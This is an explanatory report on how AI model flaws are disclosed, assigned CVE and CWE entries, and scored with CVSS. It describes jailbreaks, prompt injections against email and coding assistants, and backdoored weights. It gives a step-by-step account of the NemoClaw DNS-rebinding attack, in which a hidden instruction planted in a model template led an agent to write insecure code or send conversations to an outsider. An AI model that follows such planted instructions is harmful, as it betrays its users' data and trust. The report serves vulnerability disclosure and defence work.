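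Companies and researchers disagree about how much a report can achieve. Piao and colleagues quote Google's view that fully mitigating jailbreaks may be "completely infeasible", and OpenAI's view that model security problems are "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both views can be true, because a filter may stop every known variant of an attack and still fail against the next adaptive attacker, as most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested did. Google's argument is a good reason not to promise a complete fix, but a weaker reason to refuse reports, since blocking one class of attack is worth doing.

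Bieringer and colleagues suggest replacing the single report with *disclosure datasets*. Organisations would collect harmful inputs and share them in batches, so that developers could prepare for many attacks at once and add other protections before publication. A batch of strings that trigger leaks would probably train a filter better than a single string. But batches suit a steady flow of similar attacks better than an urgent case, because the phone numbers would keep leaking until the next batch came out.

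A deadline also does little if nobody answers. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits may encourage such silence, because a record that a company knew about a danger could help someone sue it later. They have no direct evidence that this explains xAI's silence.

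### Whether existing processes are "doomed to fail"

Bieringer and colleagues conclude from difficulties like these that adapting existing processes to AI security is bound to fail. They make a good case that some steps must change, but several of their reasons also apply to ordinary software.

Companies treat their models and training data as intellectual property, so outsiders often can't inspect a model to confirm a flaw. Makers of closed-source software also keep their code secret, but they still accept reports and publish advisories. The researcher can show that the string works using only the public chatbot. Secrecy becomes an obstacle when someone wants to prove what caused the leak, or when another company wants to learn from it. Bieringer and colleagues suggest working out the mechanism and demonstrating it on a public model, so that other companies could test their own models without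 seeing the original. Their example is almost the same as this one, a string that makes a language model repeat sensitive training data.

They also argue that the main weaknesses of AI affect nearly every model, so more reports that those weaknesses exist would be of little use. They say reporters should instead record which ones attackers exploit, and how. This is good advice about incidents, but it undervalues reports of flaws that nobody has exploited yet. Programmers know that buffer overflows exist, but a report of a particular overflow is still useful to the vendor that must fix it. Similarly, all four companies may know that language models memorise some of their training data and still not know about this string.

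The number of attacks could be a bigger problem. There are dozens or even hundreds of ways to calculate a harmful change to an input, and each altered input could count as a separate incident. A serious conventional security incident involves engineers, lawyers and press officers, and no company could bring them together for every input. Bieringer and colleagues therefore want machine-readable reports that reuse existing documents, such as *model cards*, which describe a model's purpose and limits. Such a large number of incidents is mostly a forecast, though, and they acknowledge that conventional security incidents are still more common in practice. Companies also don't need a separate report for each input. Cattell and Ghosh give the example of a spam filter. The vendor learns almost nothing from one missed email, and thousands may lead only to a larger training set, but an easy procedure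 for getting past the filter is worth reporting.

Immature defences are harder to dismiss, because they undermine the deadline. Attribution is also difficult. The leak might come from duplicated web pages, the weights of a model that one company reused, or the training code, and Bieringer and colleagues warn that proving the cause may be impossible. A company can filter phone numbers without knowing the cause, but it must trace the leak to a faulty dataset before it can warn that dataset's other users. Bieringer and colleagues admit that this difficulty also weakens their remedy for secrecy, since a demonstration on a public model works only if someone has found the right mechanism.

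People also adapt models to new uses more than they do most software. Bieringer and colleagues note that confusing red with green is dangerous in a self-driving car but much less so at a supermarket checkout that recognises apples. Developers have fine-tuned Meta's Llama models for medicine, where a leak could expose patients' data. A code library can also be harmless in one product and dangerous in another, but its maintainers can usually agree on what the code should do. For a general-purpose model, somebody has to state the intended use first, and Cattell and Ghosh's document at least gives them a place to do so.

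The same harm can come from an attack on the model or from an ordinary break-in. For example, a thief can copy a model by sending it many queries or by stealing the file. Bieringer and colleagues want reports to record the attacker's steps because the remedies differ.

Their main proposal is an independent body that would receive reports from everyone. It would check that a demonstration on a substitute model matches the original flaw, keep confidential details private, publish totals and give researchers controlled access to the data. They would rather not leave this to insurance companies or to one national government, citing the 2025 scare over US funding for MITRE's work on CVE. The body would do much of what CERT/CC already does for software, with more technical checking, so their plan adapts existing practice more than a reader would expect from the phrase "doomed to fail".

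### Sending one report to everyone affected

Others have set out to extend the existing system. CERT/CC has begun to handle AI vulnerabilities, and Householder and colleagues there published lessons from that work in 2024. That year, a workshop on testing by outsiders called for standard reports of AI flaws, disclosure programmes at AI companies and better ways to share information, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. The workshop led to a 2025 paper by Longpre and others, and eventually to FLARE-AI, a free reporting tool released in July 2026.

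To design their form for reporting model flaws, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The longest form, from MITRE, had 53 fields, and the shortest, from OpenAI, had seven. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. Only two, those of CERT/CC and Google, included a question about whether the reporter had already made the flaw public or was about to, although recipients said they needed this information to decide what was urgent.

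With FLARE-AI, our researcher would fill in one form. She would first answer three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing or sending such material can itself be a crime, so the tool directs people reporting it to the proper authorities instead. Her answers determine which other questions appear. The full form has up to 30 fields, only six of which are compulsory.

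FLARE-AI then produces a report that other organisations' software can read. She can download it and send it herself, or choose recipients from a list of AI developers, government agencies, databases and coordinators. If she tags the affected models, FLARE-AI suggests recipients. It does not keep a central store of reports by default, which makes it a less attractive target for someone looking for unfixed flaws.

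If she includes CERT/CC, her report enters the platform its staff already use for software vulnerabilities. Specialists there review it and can issue a CVE identifier if the flaw qualifies. They can also look for the same weakness in products she has never used and arrange disclosure with all the affected companies, which she would find hardest to do alone.

FLARE-AI works well for finding the right recipients and avoiding filling in the same details many times. It can't repair a model or make a company reply. Longpre and colleagues have tried early versions with security researchers, who used them to report real flaws, but they have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes. They also leave flaws that spread through fine-tuning or shared training data for later work, and the leaking string could well be one of those flaws.

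Reporting a flaw to a public database does not replace telling the companies. These databases help people learn from past cases, but Cattell and Ghosh note that the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) and the AI Incident Database had no procedure for coordinating a disclosure or for letting a vendor respond. AVID, run by a non-profit, had 53 entries in June 2025, according to Bieringer and colleagues. They counted 31 in MITRE's collection of case studies and over 1,000 in the AI Incident Database, which mostly covers harms other than security breaches. MITRE also runs a scheme for sharing AI incidents, which Bieringer and colleagues describe as the only such scheme that concentrates on AI security. Mozilla's 0DIN is a bounty programme that covers models from many companies, with separate rules for each model.

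Several proposals would create a permanent centre for sharing this information. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), where critical infrastructure operators would exchange threat warnings. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) supports the idea and argues that building on existing systems such as CVE is the quickest way to get organisations to adopt it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearinghouse that would grade each jailbreak by a published standard, notify every affected laboratory at the same time, set an embargo, and pay researchers from a fund the laboratories contribute to. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have an agreement to share such information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but the public can't see how much they use it.

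## Which model flaws receive a CVE identifier

CERT/CC and other CNAs can issue a CVE identifier for a model flaw only if the flaw qualifies under the CVE Program's rules. Read literally, the rules cover many model flaws and arguably flaws in training algorithms. In practice, CNAs usually issue identifiers for flaws in the software around a model, and specialists disagree about whether flaws in the model itself should get them too.

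### A training algorithm

In 2020 CERT/CC published a warning, numbered VU#425163, about classifiers trained by *gradient descent*. This method repeatedly calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. According to the warning, an attacker can make such a classifier give any wrong answer they choose. CERT/CC did not give the warning a CVE identifier.

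Spring and colleagues, two of whom worked at CERT/CC, asked as a thought experiment whether the flaw should have had a CVE identifier. They applied the assignment rules of the time, starting with whether the flaw violated a security policy. This is harder to judge for a classifier than for a web server, because every classifier makes some mistakes. They suggested that the owner's tolerance for error could serve as the policy. If a company accepts a classifier that misreads one road sign in a thousand, an attacker who can make it misread any sign violates that policy. But they warned that security analysts may find it difficult to reason about policies based on probabilities.

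The next step was to decide how many identifiers to assign, which depends on whether each product can be fixed independently. When many products use the same specification, each faulty product gets its own identifier if the specification can be used securely. Otherwise, they all share one. For example, floating-point arithmetic, which computers use for fractions, has known errors, but programmers know how to handle them safely. A program that fails to do so gets its own identifier, as in CVE-2006-6499. Nobody knew a secure way to train a model by gradient descent, so a single identifier would cover every product that relied on gradient descent.

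Ownership of gradient descent was less clear. A standards body maintains the specification of MD5, a file-fingerprinting method that received an identifier, but nobody maintains gradient descent, whose basic form for neural networks dates from the late 1980s. The researchers who published it are the closest equivalent to a vendor, but it would be odd to hold them responsible for fixing it. Spring and colleagues did not think this ruled out an identifier, since abandoned software can have one too.

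The flaw, VU#425163, was also within CERT/CC's scope, which covers the vulnerabilities it coordinates, and both the warning and the algorithm were public. Under the rules, CNAs were to consider nothing else, so Spring and colleagues concluded that the flaw deserved an identifier.

Several of them, and several CERT/CC analysts, nevertheless thought it belonged in CWE, the catalogue of weakness types. They were bothered that the flaw had no owner. They also pointed out that some models never receive input from an attacker, so the use of gradient descent doesn't show that a product is exploitable. Their most practical objection was that many organisations require staff to fix every vulnerability with a CVE identifier promptly, and the only known remedy for this one was to surround the model with other defences. It would also have had the maximum CVSS score, 10. A CWE entry would describe the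 problem without triggering a deadline that nobody could meet. Spring and colleagues left open whether the rules or the analysts' intuitions should change.

### Two models and a T-shirt

In another thought experiment, Spring and colleagues assigned an identifier, "CVE-tee", to trained models that anyone could download. The models were versions of two object detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2, trained on COCO, a public collection of labelled photographs. Researchers had designed a T-shirt pattern that stopped both detectors from detecting the person wearing it.

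A trained model fits the CVE rules better than an algorithm does, because it is a file with a publisher and often a version, and people may use it for years. A model's CVE record could also give more specific advice, such as making everyone on a site wear a uniform, or switching to infrared cameras because a heat pattern is harder to produce than a printed shirt.

The drawback of giving model flaws CVE identifiers is the number that might be needed. Spring and colleagues expected at most several hundred a year, compared with about 20,000 for all vulnerabilities in 2019. But they also wrote that every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences, so every machine-learning product would have an open identifier. Taken literally, that would require far more than several hundred identifiers today, since Hugging Face alone hosts thousands of popular models.

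Copies of a model would be hard to track. Faster R-CNN, for example, first appeared in MATLAB, and its developers and others then rewrote it for Python and several machine-learning frameworks. Researchers who saw an identifier as a black mark might also stop sharing their models.

### The current rules

The case for numbering VU#425163 remains about as strong under the CVE Program's current rules, which took effect in August 2026. They keep the rule about shared specifications. CNAs should assign an identifier whether or not a fix exists, and they must not decide solely on whether a product uses AI. When the CVE Program (2024) presented its technology-neutral approach to CNAs, the notes summarized it as "Open season on cloud! And AI! Anything!" If a CNA can't reach a clear decision, it should assign an identifier so that people can at least discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue. The rules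 cite MD5's identifier as an example of how an algorithm can become insecure as computers improve.

Every CVE record must name at least one affected product, with details such as the supplier and version. This is awkward for a flaw in gradient descent. A CNA could list gradient descent itself as if it were a product, or try to list the products that use it, but that list would be endless.

A CVE identifier is harder to justify for the T-shirt, because CNAs should not normally count it as a vulnerability when someone gets past an "inherently imperfect" method of detection or protection. Antivirus software is one such method, since it always misses some malware, but person detectors and jailbreak filters are imperfect too. The rule has exceptions for a method that is "fundamentally ineffective" and for a specific vulnerability in one implementation. A defence that fails against most adaptive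 attacks, like many of those that Nasr and colleagues tested, might count as fundamentally ineffective.

The CVE Program's 2024 rules made a different exception, for products that explicitly claim to detect a specific pattern and fail to do so. A flaw in a product advertised as protecting against a particular attack was therefore more likely to receive an identifier than a flaw in a product that made no such claim. The current exception depends more on how well the method works.

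The table shows how a CNA might apply the current rules to several flaws. These judgments are interpretations, and another CNA could reasonably disagree with some of them.

| Flaw | Most relevant rule | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers trained by gradient descent can be fooled | One shared identifier if there is no secure way to use a specification | Qualifies, but with no obvious product to name |
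| A T-shirt hides its wearer from a detector | Getting past imperfect detection is not normally a vulnerability | Doubtful |
| A jailbreak gets past a chatbot's safeguards | The same rule about imperfect detection | Usually no, unless the supplier calls it a vulnerability |
| An email assistant forwards private mail to a stranger | A loss of confidentiality in a product | Qualifies, with the assistant as the product |
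| Someone adds a backdoor to a popular model | A product modified to become malicious may count | The CNA can choose |
| Researchers publish a model with a backdoor for study | Deliberate flaws for research or teaching do not count | No |

The supplier usually has the first chance to decide whether a flaw receives an identifier, and CNAs should accept a supplier's view that a vulnerability exists. If a flaw is already public and the supplier declines to assign an identifier or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a *Root*, an organisation that supervises CNAs, must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. An AI company that excludes jailbreaks from its bug bounty therefore can't prevent a jailbreak from getting an identifier, though it can delay the process.

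The number of CNAs, which decide whether a flaw receives a CVE identifier, has also grown. Spring and colleagues counted about 120 in 2020, and Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports more than 530. Because the rules are so open to interpretation, CNAs may well reach different decisions on similar model flaws.

### NVIDIA's case against numbering models

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* presents the argument for keeping identifiers on the surrounding software. NVIDIA, which makes chips and software for AI, divides the flaws that people propose to number into three groups:

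- Bugs in a framework or application, such as careless handling of user sessions, should get identifiers in the usual way.
- Supply-chain problems, such as tampered weights, mostly call for checks on where files came from.
- Statistical behaviours, such as memorising training data or misreading altered images, are common to machine learning in general, so an identifier for one model would only repeat what specialists already know.

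When someone proposes a CVE identifier for a model, NVIDIA would ask whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model for an identifier to help users find and fix it. The company expects both answers to be no in almost every case.

NVIDIA compares the model to the database in an SQL injection. The database runs the attacker's query as designed, and the application that passed it on is at fault. The comparison fits model extraction well, because an application can limit the number of queries or withhold detailed probabilities. It fits prompt injection less well, because there is no defence equivalent to a parameterised query. The application's developer can limit the damage from an injected prompt, but only the model's maker can change how the model responds to it.

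That a model is working as designed is also weak evidence that it has no vulnerability. A server with a buffer overflow executes its code as written, and people deploy a sign classifier to read signs, so multiplying its weights correctly is not enough. NVIDIA's summary of CVE policy covers only confidentiality, integrity and availability. It omits the broader part of the definition, which includes behaviours that violate an implicit security policy.

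A much better argument is about whether an identifier would help. If nearly every AI product had the identifier for gradient descent, it would not help customers choose between products or help administrators decide what to install.

NVIDIA makes one possible exception, for weights that contain a backdoor because someone deliberately poisoned the training data. Such weights are a distinct file that users can find and delete, and others can reproduce the bad behaviour. Even then, NVIDIA often prefers checking where files came from to assigning an identifier. Those checks help before a download, but an identifier could also warn people who already have the file. To reach people who use fine-tuned copies, the CVE record would have to identify the original model clearly enough for them to recognise that their copy is based on it.

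### What a flaw loses without an identifier

In *No CVE, no problem?*, Keller, a product manager at the vulnerability-management company Zafran, describes the problems that arise when AI flaws don't receive CVE identifiers. Without a common identifier, reports of the same flaw appear under different names in blogs, code repositories and company advisories. Security teams can't easily tell which reports are duplicates, scanners lack a defined target, and repair deadlines are harder to set.

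Deadlines for fixing security flaws often depend on CVE identifiers. Suppose a hospital's contract requires a supplier to deal with every CVE in its products within 30 days. If a model flaw exposes patients' records but has no identifier, the supplier can leave it alone without breaking that clause. Government agencies that patch only what is in the NVD could overlook it too.

Assigning an identifier doesn't make a flaw detectable. Spring and colleagues expected that no simple scan would find vulnerable algorithms and that vendors might refuse to reveal which algorithms they use. They warned that the identifiers might then have no practical effect, because nobody would connect them to the systems in use.

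The hospital's contract could also backfire. If gradient descent had a CVE identifier, the supplier of an image classifier would be in breach after 30 days unless it withdrew the product. The hospital would probably grant a permanent exception. If staff had to do this for many model flaws, they might start approving exceptions without thinking, including for flaws they could do something about.

### What would settle the disagreement

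Both sides value identifiers because they help people act. Much of the disagreement is therefore factual and concerns whether operators find and protect affected systems sooner when a model flaw has an identifier. The CVE Program could test this by assigning identifiers to some flaws in widely used open-weight models and comparing them with similar flaws that researchers publish without identifiers. It would need to measure how many affected systems operators found, how long they took to protect them, and how much time they spent on records that led to no useful action.

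A CVE identifier for a model would probably be much more useful to operators with a complete AI bill of materials, because without a list of the models they use, they would have little to match the identifier against.

Operators also need to be able to act on the flaw. Suppose version 2.1 of a model follows an injected instruction 60% of the time and version 2.2 does so 5% of the time. An identifier for version 2.1 would give its users a good reason to upgrade, even though version 2.2 is only partly fixed. The current rules let a CNA give the remaining flaw a new identifier or keep using the old one. Repeated partial fixes could produce a long series of identifiers, or a single identifier that stays open for years.

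Gradient descent meets neither condition, and the analysts who preferred a CWE entry had the better argument. An identifier looks more useful for a backdoored file or a particular model that has a safer replacement. NVIDIA's question about usefulness is therefore a better guide than a general rule against identifiers for models.

### The AI Working Group's draft guidance

According to Keller, the CVE Program's AI Working Group began in August 2024 to decide which AI flaws should qualify. That December, a board member warned that outside organisations might define the scope if the programme did not (CVE Program, 2024). *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (CVE Program, 2025) shows that the group was drafting a document for the Board the following month. The group had also asked its members which specific cases they would assign a CVE identifier. The CVE Program described the results as "surprisingly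 mixed", which suggests that even specialists were reading the same rules differently.

By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release products containing AI, covering problems such as prompt injection and unsafe deserialization. According to the CVE Program's minutes, the group attributed most issues to applications that use models rather than to the models themselves, much as NVIDIA does. Participants also saw a need for precise guidance on how vulnerabilities differ from weaknesses and exploits. At another meeting, the CVE Program's Board referred a discussion to the group about the minimum requirements for an identifier in unclear cases.

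Keller reports that, in the group's early conclusions, a prompt injection generally doesn't qualify if it only gets past a detector or safeguard. It can qualify if it leads to a conventional security failure, such as exposing personal data or reaching hidden functions. For example, the email assistant has a vulnerability if a stranger's message can make it forward private mail, but no identifier is needed if the message only makes it write its summary as a poem. This distinction fits the current rules well, but CNAs can't treat it as policy because Keller's article is an outside account of unfinished work.

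The playbook still appears to be a draft. The August 2026 rules recommend several other documents to CNAs, none of them about AI. Meanwhile, the programme has been busy with ordinary software bugs that AI tools find. More than 700 people registered for its July forum on the subject (CVE Program, 2026). Participants described long backlogs and a sharp rise in reports, many of them duplicates or false alarms.

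The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* responds to the same pressure. It would let leading AI companies assign CVE identifiers to vulnerabilities they find in other suppliers' products, after a person has checked each one. Under the pilot, these companies should not assign an identifier if a flaw appears only in an unsupported set-up or has no meaningful practical relevance, which is stricter than the general advice to assign one when in doubt. Overloaded CNAs have little reason to seek out model flaws that nobody can fully fix, so the backlog may delay decisions about those flaws too.

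### Three identifiers and the flaws behind them

Apple's CVE-2019-8760 is the clearest of the three cases in which a model flaw received an identifier. It concerns Face ID, which unlocks a phone when it recognises the owner's face. Spring and colleagues report that Apple fixed the problem by "improving Face ID machine learning models", but the company has not released details of its response.

The Face ID case had few of the usual difficulties. Face ID has an obvious security policy, which is to keep everyone but the owner out. Apple owned both the model and the product, accepted that there was a vulnerability, and could send out a new model in a software update. The identifier refers to an Apple product, but Apple fixed the flaw by changing what the model had learned. The case therefore shows that the CVE process can handle a model flaw when one company controls both the model and the product,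 but it provides little evidence about a model that thousands of other developers have adapted.

GitLab's CVE-2024-3303 involves both a model and the application around it. GitLab is a platform where programmers store code and discuss problems in entries called issues, some of which are private. According to the CVE Program's record, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting in GitLab* (2025), an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. The record lists affected versions from 16.0 onwards and fixes in 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2.

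An administrator can handle this record like any other, by checking the version number and upgrading. The case also passes the working group's test, because private information leaked. But the administrator can't tell from the fixed version numbers whether the model stopped following injected instructions. GitLab may have blocked the attack by limiting what the model could read or where its output could go, so another application using the same model might still be vulnerable.

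NVIDIA's CVE-2026-65105 looks like a model flaw from its effects, but its cause was an AI software bug. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia NemoClaw flaw let attackers poison the model* (2026) describes how researchers at Oasis Security exploited NemoClaw, a tool for running AI agents inside a sandbox. NemoClaw can use a model on the developer's own computer through a server called Ollama. To let the sandbox reach Ollama, NemoClaw opened the server to every network connection on the machine. Ollama did not require a password, and one of its two substitute checks did not run in this configuration. The attack then worked as follows:

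1. The developer visits the attacker's website.
2. The attacker changes the site's domain name so that it points to the developer's own computer. This trick is called *DNS rebinding*.
3. The browser still treats the page and the new address as the same site, so the page can send commands to Ollama.
4. The page copies the model's *template*, which turns a conversation into the raw text that the model reads. It adds a hidden instruction and saves the altered template.

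From then on, the model received the attacker's instruction with every message, even in a new chat. The attacker could instruct the agent to write insecure code or send conversations to an outsider. The model's name, size and other details looked normal.

The attack did not need to change the model's weights, and better software around the same weights would have prevented it, so assigning the identifier to NemoClaw was right whichever view one takes of model flaws. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) reports that NVIDIA has released a patch. But closing the server to attackers does not undo changes they have already made. A scanner that checks only NemoClaw's version could therefore approve a computer whose model still has the altered template.

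NVIDIA has also followed its own advice for prompt injection. The UAE Cyber Security Council's *Multiple Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes earlier updates for flaws, including information disclosure through prompt injection. The CVE identifiers for those flaws also belong to the NemoClaw application, not to a model.

### CWE entries for AI

CWE can describe a type of flaw without naming a vendor, version or fix, which is why some CERT/CC analysts preferred it for gradient descent. In 2020 it covered little of AI. Spring and colleagues checked 11 kinds of deliberate attack listed by a project that Microsoft and Harvard led, and found a matching CWE entry for only one.

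That entry, CWE-1039, covers automated recognition systems that don't adequately detect or handle inputs altered by an attacker. The stickers on road signs and the T-shirt both exploit this weakness. Cisco reports that version 4.15 of the catalogue updated CWE-1039 as an AI-related weakness and added CWE-1426, which covers software that doesn't properly check a model's output. An application that runs any command its model writes would have this second weakness, and a programmer can fix it by adding checks.

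Version 4.16 of the Common Weakness Enumeration then added CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. It covers products that build prompts in which the model cannot distinguish a user's input from the developer's instructions. The catalogue treats it as a kind of command injection and names it in the same way as older entries. "Neutralization" usually means making special characters harmless, as when a program prevents an apostrophe from ending a database query. No method fully neutralizes the input to a prompt, so almost any application that gives a model untrusted text could fit the description to some degree.

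CWE-1427 is also narrower than people might expect. According to its guidance, a jailbreak may have a different root cause, and so may an attack through a third-party source that the application should not have trusted. The stranger's message to the email assistant might therefore need another label, although most people would call it prompt injection. The entry does cover weaknesses that arise during training because the developers didn't account for malicious inputs, so responsibility can extend to the model's maker.

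None of these three entries covers poisoning, membership inference or model extraction. Keller reports that a CWE working group has been drafting more families of AI weaknesses, which future CVE records could cite.

So far, 32 CVE records cite CWE-1427. One of them, CVE-2026-136267 from November 2026, concerns Kiro Web, an Amazon coding service. An attacker might have been able to run commands in a customer's online workspace by getting the agent to repeat specially written text. The flaw depended on which model the agent used, and the record lists five models as examples, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. Amazon fixed the service, and customers did not need to do anything.

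This record shows that a CNA can issue an identifier for an application and still mention the models involved. But the record lists only Kiro Web as an affected product and names the models in the written description. Another company that uses GLM-5 would therefore not find the record by searching for that model in the product list, even if its own application had a similar problem.

Other records with this label describe much milder flaws or don't belong under it. VulnCheck, a security company, issued CVE-2026-126767 for a chat assistant that users could persuade to reveal its hidden instructions. IBM used the same label for CVE-2026-124158, a flaw that could let an operating system run an attacker's code because a library was improperly specified. The description has nothing to do with language models, so the label is probably a mistake, but an automatic count of prompt injections would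 include it.

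## What happens when CVSS is applied to a model flaw

Many organisations use scores from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to decide which vulnerabilities to fix first. An analyst can also score a model flaw, but the score depends heavily on where the model is used. The same flaw in image classifiers can score 10.0, 7.5 or 5.9. CVSS works better on a whole application, such as an email assistant that leaks mail, although experts can still disagree by almost two points.

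### Eight answers and a formula

The *base score* in CVSS version 3.1 depends on eight metrics. FIRST, which maintains CVSS, assigns a constant to each possible value of seven of them. The eighth, scope, determines which version of the formula applies.

| Metric | What it measures | Answers and constants |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | How close the attacker must get | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
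| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker can't control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction (UI) | Whether another person must do something | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the damage reaches something under a different security authority | Unchanged or changed |
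| Confidentiality (C), integrity (I), availability (A) | How much of each the attack destroys | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

If the scope changes, low and high privileges count as 0.68 and 0.5 instead.

The first four constants measure how easy the attack is:

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The last three give an impact sub-score (ISS):

ISS = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)

One high rating gives an ISS of 0.56, two give about 0.81, and three give about 0.91, so each additional kind of damage raises the score by less than the one before.

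If the scope is unchanged:

Impact = 6.42 × ISS

Score = Impact + Exploitability

If the scope changes:

Impact = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)^15

Score = 1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability)

In both cases, the maximum is 10 and the analyst rounds the result up to one decimal place. If the impact is zero or less, the overall score is 0. Scores of 9.0 or higher are "critical", those from 7.0 to 8.9 "high", and those from 4.0 to 6.9 "medium".

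These constants come from expert judgement. FIRST's specialists assigned metric values and severity levels to real vulnerabilities, then worked with Deloitte & Touche to fit a formula to them. NIST's *Measuring the CVSS Base Score Equation* found that the formula's scores differ by only 0.13 points on average from those of the closest scoring system that fully agrees with the experts' recorded opinions. The formula therefore works as its designers intended, and problems in scoring model flaws are more likely to come from the questions analysts must answer or from how they answer them.

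### From 10.0 to 5.9

Spring and colleagues tried to score VU#425163, CERT/CC's warning that an attacker can make classifiers trained by gradient descent give any wrong answer. FIRST tells analysts to assume a reasonable worst case, so the team looked for plausible uses of such classifiers in which the flaw would do serious damage.

They decided that an attacker could submit images over a network, automate the attack, and succeed without an account or any action by a user. The scope changed because a fooled classifier can alter the behaviour of the car or robot that contains it. Integrity was high because the classifier's answers were wrong. Availability was also high, because an attacker who forced a Tesla on autopilot to change lanes could make it crash. They assumed no loss of confidentiality. CVSS records these answers as a *vector*:

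AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:C/C:N/I:H/A:H

The score then follows in four steps:

1. Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887
2. ISS = 1 − (1 − 0)(1 − 0.56)(1 − 0.56) = 0.8064
3. Impact = 7.52 × (0.8064 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.8064 − 0.02)^15 = 5.846 − 0.088 = 5.758
4. Score = 1.08 × (5.758 + 3.887) = 10.42, which the cap reduces to 10.0

Now suppose the classifier sorts photos on a website. A wrong label doesn't affect any other system or stop the site from working, so the scope is unchanged and there is no loss of availability. The ISS falls to 0.56 and the impact to 3.595. Adding the same exploitability of 3.887 gives 7.482, which rounds up to 7.5.

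If the site also crops each photo at random before classifying it, an altered photo may fool the classifier only with some crops. An analyst could reasonably rate the attack complexity as high, which would lower exploitability to 2.221 and the score to 5.9.

The flaw's rating has dropped from critical to medium, although the training method and its weakness are the same in all three cases. Spring and colleagues thought 10.0 was probably unreasonable, or at least out of line with the scores of other vulnerabilities. They suspected that CVSS was at fault, and suggested that a decision tree called SSVC would be easier to adapt. They had the most difficulty deciding what counts as a "reasonable" worst case for an algorithm with so many uses.

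FIRST places threats to life and property outside CVSS 3.1, so the formula has no term for an injured passenger and counts the crash only as a loss of the car's availability.

### Success rates and transfer

CVSS 3.1 rates attack complexity as either low or high. It is low if an attacker can expect "repeatable success", and high if success takes measurable effort or depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. The choice changes the score by at most 1.8 points.

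CVSS rates attack complexity as low or high, depending partly on whether an attacker can expect repeatable success. This is too coarse for model flaws. In the coding test with the stronger version of Shade, Anthropic's defences against prompt injection reduced the success rate per attempt from 56.87% to 12.80%. One analyst might decide that neither rate counts as repeatable success and give both systems the same score. Another might decide that only 56.87% counts, and lower the score for the defended system. An attack that worked 0.1% of the time would probably get the same rating as one that worked 12.80% of the time. Even the right rating for a 5% success rate is debatable, because a persistent attacker can have a high chance of succeeding at least once.

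CVSS 3.1 has optional *temporal* metrics that come a little closer to describing a model flaw. One of them distinguishes exploit code that works in every situation from code that works in most, but the difference lowers the score by only 3%. Another describes the available fix, which can be an official fix, a temporary fix or an unofficial workaround. An official fix, which FIRST defines as a complete solution, lowers a score of 10.0 to 9.5. None of these options describes a new model version that permanently reduces an attack's success rate from 60% to 5%.

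CVSS scores also don't reflect how many models an attack works on. If a string of text makes chatbots from four companies leak phone numbers, the score is the same as if it worked on only one. FIRST deliberately excludes the number of affected customers from the score and leaves each organisation to consider it separately. This causes fewer problems for a flaw in a shared code library, because people can look up which products contain the library. But somebody has to try an attack on another model to find out whether it transfers.

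### Settings and permissions

A base score is meant to apply everywhere, so organisations should adjust it with *environmental* metrics. These let them rate how much confidentiality, integrity and availability matter in a particular system, and change any base metric values that don't apply there.

For example, the photo classifier's score of 7.5 assumes that integrity has medium importance. A shop that uses the classifier to suggest tags that staff check anyway could set the importance to low, which reduces the score to 5.7. A hospital that uses it to sort scans could choose high, which raises the score to 9.3. CVSS can therefore reflect the setting, but only if the user makes this adjustment. NIST publishes only base assessments in the NVD, so anyone who copies the public score gets the general worst case.

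Physical attacks on models are also hard to score. Someone who puts stickers on a road sign doesn't reach the car over a network, but doesn't touch it either, and CVSS defines a physical attack as one that requires touching the target. Neither "network" nor "physical" describes the attack vector well, but switching from network to physical lowers the score from 7.5 to 4.6 if the other answers stay the same.

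The damage an attack on an agent can do depends mainly on the agent's tools. The table shows the scores for a prompt injection against three versions of the email assistant. All three use the same model and receive the same kind of message from a stranger. The scores assume that attack complexity is low, the attacker needs no privileges, scope is unchanged, and the user must ask for a summary.

| What the assistant can do | Result of the injection | C / I / A | Score |
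|---|---|---|---|
| Write summaries | A misleading summary | None / low / none | 4.3 |
| Write summaries and forward mail | The attacker also gets private mail | High / low / none | 7.1 |
| Read, send and delete all mail | The attacker controls the mailbox | High / high / high | 8.8 |

CVSS can reflect permissions when an analyst scores a finished application, but not when the analyst scores the model alone, because the model's maker doesn't know which tools each customer will connect. Even an application can be hard to score if customers add their own tools. FIRST tells analysts to assume whatever configuration the attack needs, so almost every injection against such a product could get the worst-case score of 8.8. A customer whose assistant only writes summaries would then have to work out the lower score without the supplier's help.

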